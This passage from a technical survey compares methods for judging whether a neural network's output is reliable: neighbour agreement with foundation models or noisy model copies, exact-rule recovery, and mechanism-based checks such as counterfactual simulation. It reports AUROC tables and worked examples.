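If a network has placed an input in the wrong part of its feature space, distances measured in that space may not reveal the error. In *Great Models Think Alike*, Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023) therefore compare the classifier with a foundation model, a large network trained on general data. They check whether the input is close to the same training images in both models' feature spaces.

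Deng and colleagues compare how the classifier's space and the foundation model's space order an input's neighbours. They can't compare the feature vectors themselves, because the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, and one may be a rotated copy of the other. Rotation doesn't change the order of the neighbours. They take the k training images nearest to the input in the classifier's space and look up their positions in the foundation model's ranking. An image at position i adds 1/log(i + 1), and the agreement score is the total divided by the highest total possible.

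With k = 3, if the classifier's three nearest images are first, third and fifth in the other model's ranking, the agreement is 0.89. If they are 50th, 60th and 70th, it is 0.24.

Agreement then sets a *temperature*, a number by which the software divides all the class scores before applying softmax:

τ = t + s × agreement.

The two constants t and s come from labelled validation data. Suppose t is 3, s is −2.5, and the class scores are 3 and 1. An agreement of 0.8 then gives a temperature of 1 and the usual probability of 0.88, while an agreement of 0.4 gives a temperature of 2 and a probability of 0.73. Schmaltz's formula has the same form, with a temperature of 1/(d × ln(2 + q)). Both methods adjust the confidence for each input separately without changing the predicted class.

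Deng and colleagues tested the method with two foundation models. One was CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. These are AUROCs for errors:

| Test images | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, with agreement | ViT-B/16, softmax | ViT-B/16, with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.942 | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.778 | 0.928 | 0.924 | 0.935 |
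| CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.910 | 0.927 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.777 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.884 |
| ImageNet | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.874 |
| ImageNet objects as sketches | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.833 |

The gain of 0.15 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is far larger than any gain from adding distance to confidence in Shin and Kim's tests, but most of the other gains are small. About half of the vision transformer's gain on ImageNet came from fitting a single temperature for all images, which needs no second model.

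The large gains probably come from the second model's greater ability. Error detection improved as the foundation model's nearest neighbours classified the same images more accurately. Deng and colleagues' mathematical argument also assumes that the foundation model is right about the input, and bounds the classifier's error by how much the two models differ. A user who can run the stronger model could use it to classify the images, which might avoid the errors instead of flagging them. Checking whether the models agree makes most sense when the user has to keep the original classifier, for example because a regulator has approved it.

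A second model adds less if it was trained on the same data as the first. Deng and colleagues compared many foundation models and found that those with the same training data gave similar agreement scores, even when their architectures differed. They therefore recommend combining models with different training data.

### Agreement among versions of one model

In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2026) use neighbours to judge models that produce only features. These models give no output probability to consult, because other people build classifiers on the features later. Park and colleagues call an input's features reliable if those classifiers do well on that input, averaged over many tasks.

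One method trains ten versions of a model from different random starts and finds the input's k nearest reference examples in each. For every pair of versions, it divides the number of examples that the two lists share by the number that appear in either. If the lists are A, B, C, D and A, B, C, E, the result is 3/5, or 0.6. The input's score rises with the average of these results over all pairs.

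The agreement score can flag inputs that a distance score misses. For example, a picture of a fox lies right beside a dog in one version's feature space and right beside a cat in another's. Its nearest example is close in both, so a distance score marks it as familiar. But its lists of neighbours have little in common, so the agreement score marks it as unreliable.

Park and colleagues prove that one shared neighbour limits how much the later classifiers can disagree. Suppose a reference example lies within ε of the input in every version, and no classifier stretches feature distances by more than a factor L. Then the variance of the classifiers' predictions for the input is at most

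(√2 × L × ε + σ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of their predictions for the reference example. If L is 1, ε is 0.1 and σ is 0.05, the standard deviation for the input is at most 0.19. This limits disagreement and not error, since ten classifiers can agree on a wrong answer.

They measured how well each score ranks inputs by the later classifiers' performance, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. These are the figures for small networks trained on CIFAR-100 without labels, by three different methods:

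| Training method | Distance, ten models | Agreement, ten models | Distance, one model | Agreement, one model with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| BYOL | −0.07 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| MoCo | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

A Kendall's τ of 0.26 is modest, meaning that about 63% of pairs are in the right order. Agreement's main advantage is consistency, since it had a positive correlation in every setting, while distance was sometimes worse than a random ranking. Distance did slightly better than agreement for one larger MoCo network on CIFAR-10. When the later tasks used images from other collections, the length of the feature vector did about as well as agreement.

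MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model’s reliability before it’s deployed* lists the large amount of computation needed to train ten models as a limitation of the original 2024 version. Park and colleagues instead add random noise to the weights of a single model and compare the noisy copies, which gives the last column of the table. Because the copies agree about everything when there is too little noise and about nothing when there is too much, Park and colleagues choose the level at which the scores of the training examples are most spread out. This requires no labels.

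### What each method needs

All these methods need stored examples, but they differ in what else the user has to supply:

| Method | Kept for use | Extra work per input | Labelled data besides the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal calibration of a distance | training features and one factor | neighbour search | at least 19 examples for 95%, preferably about 1,000 |
| Similarity-Distance-Magnitude | adaptor, and 1,000 features per training example | adaptor and neighbour search | a calibration set that covers every class |
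| Rank fusion | density model and calibration ranks | one density | enough to choose a cut-off |
| Agreement with a foundation model | a second model, and two sets of features | running the second model, two neighbour searches | a validation set to fit two constants |
| Agreement among noisy copies | ten versions of the model, and features from each | ten runs, ten neighbour searches | none for the score, some for the cut-off |

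Storage is rarely an obstacle. The adaptor's features for 18,000 reviews come to at most 18 million numbers. Deng and colleagues' method outperformed plain confidence with only 2,000 stored CIFAR images, and its results levelled off between 10,000 and 20,000 images.

Search time can matter more. In Hu and colleagues' tests on QM9, finding the neighbours took about 1% as long as running the network when there were 8 features, and nearly twice as long when there were 64. With a million stored examples, the search took about seven times as long as running a large graph network. That may still take less computation than an ensemble, since training the graph network once took about 11,000 GPU hours.

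Some users can't get the features, because many commercial language models don't expose their hidden states. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, suggests building substitute features from whatever output the model returns. The training examples can also be unavailable, for instance when they are another hospital's patient records. Every method in the table except rank fusion with a fitted density has to search those examples or a substitute set.

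The largest drawback of abstaining is often the share of inputs left unanswered. Hu and colleagues' extra cut-off for distant molecules would reject about a tenth of ordinary ones. Schmaltz's rule left 32% of ordinary reviews and 99% of the posts unanswered. Deng and colleagues measure only how well their scores rank inputs, as do Park and colleagues, so a user would need labelled data to work out what share would go unanswered.

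If a hospital's system rejects 99% of the slides from a new laboratory, it avoids many errors, but pathologists have to read nearly all of those slides. Their diagnoses provide the labels that the system lacks. The hospital can use some of the labeled slides to recalibrate the system and add the others to its stored examples, and the system may then answer on more of the next batch.

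## Judging the computation instead of the distance

A program that adds numbers column by column, carrying whenever a column passes nine, gets 48,213 + 7,909 right even if nobody has tested it on numbers above 20. A program that adds the same way but never carries gets 15 + 14 right, gives 20 for 15 + 15, and gets 20,000 + 30,000 right. Its errors depend on whether a sum needs a carry, and a sum's distance from those already checked is almost no help in predicting that.

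An output's reliability depends on the computation that produced it, which is the general objection to judging outputs by distance in input space or feature space. A model can be wrong even close to its training data unless it has learned the right rule, in which case it is also right far from that data. Pizzochero and Ratti's view that distant successes look like luck doesn't fit a program that follows the right rule, because anyone can read its steps.

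Training can also produce such programs. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), which develops the objection, cites a system by Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette that learned from the integers 0 to 6 and produced a program that works on integers of any size.

### Exactness at inference

Their first premise is that good results on the training data carry over to other inputs only if the model computes the same thing as the process that generated the data. They call this *structural equivalence*, meaning that the model's parts and operations correspond to those of the process in a way that preserves its relations on every permitted input. For example, code that multiplies x by itself is structurally equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, but a network fitted to examples of x² is not, however small its error on those examples.

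The second premise is about what networks can compute. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, and the last piece extends forever beyond the data. If the network learned x² between −3 and 3, its slope near 3 is about 6, so farther out it returns roughly 6x − 9. That gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100.

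There is a small error close to the data as well. A straight piece of width h that joins two points on a curve f misses the curve by up to

h² × max |f″| / 8,

where f″ is the second derivative. For x², pieces 0.5 wide miss by up to 0.0625. More data helps the network place its pieces better, but the pieces stay straight.

The same premise predicts where networks succeed. The function |x| is two straight pieces, and a ReLU network trained on a range that includes the bend at zero extrapolates it with essentially no error. The training data must also be enough to determine the whole function. A network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it was trained on only three of them, it won't produce the other forty-seven.

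The third premise is that the limits of every fitted part used to compute an output also limit that output. Rocha and colleagues tested this with the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, using networks that calculate r exactly and fit only the rest. At new angles, the networks' error was 0.046, about the same as the 0.049 on familiar inputs. At new radii, it was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for ordinary networks. An input with a new angle and one with a new radius can be equally far from the training data, so distance between raw inputs would not distinguish them.

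A model can meet the criterion no matter how much approximation its training involved, as long as it executes the rule it learned when it answers.

Most users don't need exactness, though. The threshold c/(1 + c) requires only that an output be right often enough. Nobody knows an exact rule for recognising a tumour, yet Pizzochero and Ratti's network worked well on another hospital's slides. Rocha and colleagues argue for the criterion but don't claim to prove it. They also limit the claim about runaway errors to networks that predict an unbounded number and don't normalise their activations. Other networks often drift towards a constant answer, which may look more plausible but has no better basis.

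### An experiment on what the data settle

If reliability depends on the rule, then so does whether the training data settle the answer to a distant question. To show this, Rocha and colleagues generated data from

f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²).

The 1,200 training points lie in a quarter-ring with radii from 1 to 2.2, and the test queries lie in the same quarter at radii from 2.2 to 4.

The quantity u = x² + y² runs from 1 to 4.84 in the training data and from 4.84 to 16 in the queries. A sine wave repeats every 2π (about 6.28), so a query is settled if subtracting 6.28 once or twice brings its u back into the training range. At radius 3, u is 9, and 9 − 6.28 = 2.72, which the training data cover. At radius 2.5, u is 6.25, and subtracting any whole number of periods leaves it outside the range. The settled queries form two bands, with u from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16. These bands hold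 56.2% of the queries by calculation and held 56.3% in the sample.

The exact model searches through formulas. It builds candidates from the raw coordinates and a fixed list of operations that includes the sine, then scores each by its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. It found sin(x² + y²) with a mean squared error of about 10⁻³². This is about thirty orders of magnitude below the error of the best different formula, and the gap is visible from the training data alone.

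For comparison, they trained an ensemble of six networks and measured each query's distance to its nearest training point:

| | Settled queries | Other queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to nearest training point | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Disagreement within the ensemble | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Error of the ensemble | 4.43 | 4.21 |
| Error of the recovered formula | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | not given |

The true values stay between −1 and 1, so an error above 4 is more than twice the width of their range. The networks disagreed by less than a quarter of their error, so they looked far more reliable than they were. Rocha and colleagues explain a similar failure on 1/r² by noting that ReLU networks all extrapolate in a straight line in the same direction, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

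The settled queries looked more uncertain than the unsettled ones by both distance and disagreement. A settled query was farther out than an unsettled one 69% of the time, and the networks disagreed more about it 67% of the time. The figure for distance follows from the order of the bands, which are unsettled, settled, unsettled and settled, moving outward from the training data. If the queries had stopped at a radius of 3.68, before the last settled band, the AUROC for distance would have been exactly 0.5. The size of the effect therefore depends on where the test ends, but no outer limit would have made small distances a useful sign that the data settle the answer.

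### Whose answer is settled?

Rocha and colleagues call it a false abstention when a distance score rejects a settled query. That label fits the question, since someone with the formula could answer it, but not the network's output, which was badly wrong on both groups. The settled queries had larger distances and slightly larger errors than the other group. A user who has only the network should abstain on all these queries, so a distance score that rejects them all is correct for that user.

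The 56.3% also depends on how much of the formula one uses. The partition uses the sine's period, but a sine wave is also symmetric, since sin(π − u) = sin(u). The query at radius 2.5 therefore has the same answer as a training point with u = 3.17. Together, the period and the symmetry are enough to determine the answer to every test query from the training points, and the whole formula gives every answer directly.

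The search had favourable conditions, because a known law generated the data and the list of operations included the sine, which the correct formula contains. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the list, the search returned a wrong formula without a warning, and that formula passed their test for a clear winner. The only sign of trouble was its mean squared error of 0.022, which was far too large for such clean data. With noisy measurements, an error of that size would be harder to interpret.

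Noise also makes the right formula harder to find. *Func-JEPA* (2026) describes a method that recovers formulas from 64 samples of a function. The method found the exact formula for 80.0% of 300 test functions when the samples were clean, 63.0% with 0.1% noise, and 44.7% with 1% noise. At the highest noise level, the typical mistake was a single wrong constant. Distance from the samples then matters again, because the error can grow as inputs move farther away. If the search had returned sin(1.01u) instead of sin(u), the error would be about 0.005 at u = 1 and 0.15 at u = 16.

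Whether data determine an answer depends on which hypotheses are being considered. *SILICA* (2026), a test of learning invented languages, gives an example with 256 possible languages. Stated rules reduce them to 128, and three dictionary facts reduce those to 16. The procedure translates the query under all 16 and answers only if the translations agree. This procedure doesn't measure distance, but its answers are guaranteed to be correct only if the true language is among the original 256.

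Such a failure can go unnoticed. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), a similar procedure issued correct certificates about a network's behaviour in all 53,496 runs in which the network belonged to the assumed class. When the network was outside the class, the procedure's candidates still agreed, but the certificates were worthless. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) applies the idea to the geometry of 3D scenes. Its method detects a mechanism outside the assumed family only if the fit is bad enough, which happened in 4% of scenes for a water-like surface.

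### Checking for a familiar mechanism

Nobody can write down the rule for most of what a language model does, but researchers can sometimes identify part of how it reaches an answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses this partial knowledge to judge outputs on unfamiliar prompts. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposes a related idea. Its example is a model whose predicted camera images show a diamond still in its vault. The method would find the normal reason for this prediction on trusted data, then test whether the same reason explains the prediction on a new input or whether something else does, such as tampering with the camera.

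In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model reads that William and Elizabeth were working at a school and that William decided to give a computer to someone. It has to name the person mentioned only once. Earlier research had found that models solve this by working out whether that name came first or second. The method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether a new answer came about in the same way:

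1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Find the directions in the hidden state that carry the variable, here "first" or "second". The software copies the part of one prompt's hidden state along some candidate directions into another prompt's, lets the model finish, and adjusts the directions until the answers change as expected.
3. Run the new prompt and copy the same part of its hidden state into several of the familiar prompts.
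4. Count how often the familiar prompts now give the answer they should. If the new prompt's answer was its second name, each of them should switch to its own second name or stay there.

The copying step is

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P keeps only the part along the chosen directions. If the hidden states are (2, 7) and (−1, 4) and the variable lies along the first number, the result is (−1, 7). Everything else about the familiar prompt stays the same.

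The other tasks were to say whether a price lies between two bounds, name a city's country, answer MMLU exam questions, and refuse questions about Harry Potter when instructed to. Huang and colleagues changed each task in two ways that made Llama 3 8B less accurate but kept the right answer, or the way to find it, the same. The table gives AUROCs for telling right outputs from wrong ones. Its confidence column shows the best of four versions in each row, which favours confidence. The probe uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

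| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price: different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Price: typos | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| Name: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Name: reworded | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.815 |
| Country: Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Country: unbalanced examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam: different option labels | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
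| Exam: distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Refusal: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Refusal: reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation averaged 0.86 over the ten rows, compared with 0.72 for the best single version of confidence and 0.71 for the probe. On unaltered prompts, counterfactual simulation averaged 0.90 and the probe 0.88, so its advantage over the probe appeared mostly when the prompts changed.

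A further test on cities made the change progressively harder by varying the one country that all the prompt's example cities came from. The model's accuracy fell from 89% with Vietnam to 72% with Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

The average includes the name and price tasks, where nobody needs the score because anyone who knows the rule can compute the right answer with a few lines of code. The city task is a better test, because someone can know that the model retrieves a country before it answers without knowing which country is right. The method beat the best confidence score by 0.004 and 0.040 on the exams, where the known mechanism covers only the choice among lettered options, not law or algebra.

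### The same method on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tried the approach on a harder problem in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each was correct with a single "Yes" or "No". To determine when to trust that answer, Campos and colleagues located the part of the hidden state that controls it, then trained a *value probe*, a classifier that takes only that part as input.

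When the test programs were in a different language from the training programs, the value probe reached an AUROC of 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the whole hidden state and 0.643 for confidence. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. The methods did worse when the programs changed from programming puzzles to practical tasks. For Qwen3-Coder, every trained method fell to an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.49, below confidence at 0.55.

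Finding the part of a network that controls an answer doesn't show whether the answer is right, because a wrong "Yes" can pass through the same part as a right one. At some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the located part between two prompts produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time. But a probe on that part predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than a probe on random directions.

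### What each check requires

Two other methods examine the computation without knowing in advance what it should be. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) maps which internal features influenced which others while a model wrote one step of its reasoning. A classifier trained on labelled steps then detects wrong ones from summaries of these maps, such as the number of active features and how densely they connect. Its AUROC was 0.925 on arithmetic, compared with 0.765 for the best of the other methods, and 0.702 compared with 0.626 on school mathematics problems. The patterns differed between kinds of task, so each kind needs its own labels. Zhao and colleagues also consider the method too slow for routine use.

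*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by how hard a model's hidden states must be pushed before the answer changes. The pushes run both ways along the direction of the word the model seemed about to use, and computing the score requires no labels. Wrong answers tended to change under smaller pushes. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B's right answers withstood an average push of 0.151, relative to the size of the hidden state, compared with 0.047 for its wrong answers. Across five sets of questions and three models, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. It was below 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, which makes sense if a false answer can also be hard to change.

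| Check | What someone must already know | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact rule | a set of formulas that contains it | the training data |
| Counterfactual simulation | a variable the model computes on the way to its answer | familiar prompts with known answers |
| Map of the computation | nothing about the rule or mechanism | right and wrong steps for each kind of task |
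| Push needed to change the answer | nothing about the rule or mechanism | none for the score |

All of these methods except the first also require access to the model's internal states, as feature distance does. Counterfactual simulation needs an extra run of the model for every familiar prompt it uses.

### Is a mechanism check still based on the representation?

Searching for the exact rule doesn't use the network's feature space, because it replaces the network with a formula and then depends on whether that formula is right. Counterfactual simulation does use it, since its evidence comes from the network's hidden states. The value probe is even closer to a distance measure. It gives low scores to inputs that fall between the regions for different values of the variable, and Huang and colleagues expect the same for some inputs outside all of those regions. Its score therefore reflects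 an input's position in feature space, measured only along directions that affect the answer. Truth probes also use selected directions, but these are selected for their correlation with the labels.

The choice of directions clearly matters. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the six located directions reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 after a change of programming language, while probes on six random directions reached 0.48 to 0.61. It is less clear whether intervening also helps. Campos and colleagues found that reading the located part did as well as copying it into other prompts, but in Huang and colleagues' ten settings, reading averaged 0.75 and copying 0.86.

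A mechanism check can miss some of the same errors as feature distance. The network that classified a dog as a cat probably relied on the same traits it uses for real cats, so its mechanism would look familiar. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only things that leave the task the same, whereas introducing dogs changes which answers are right.
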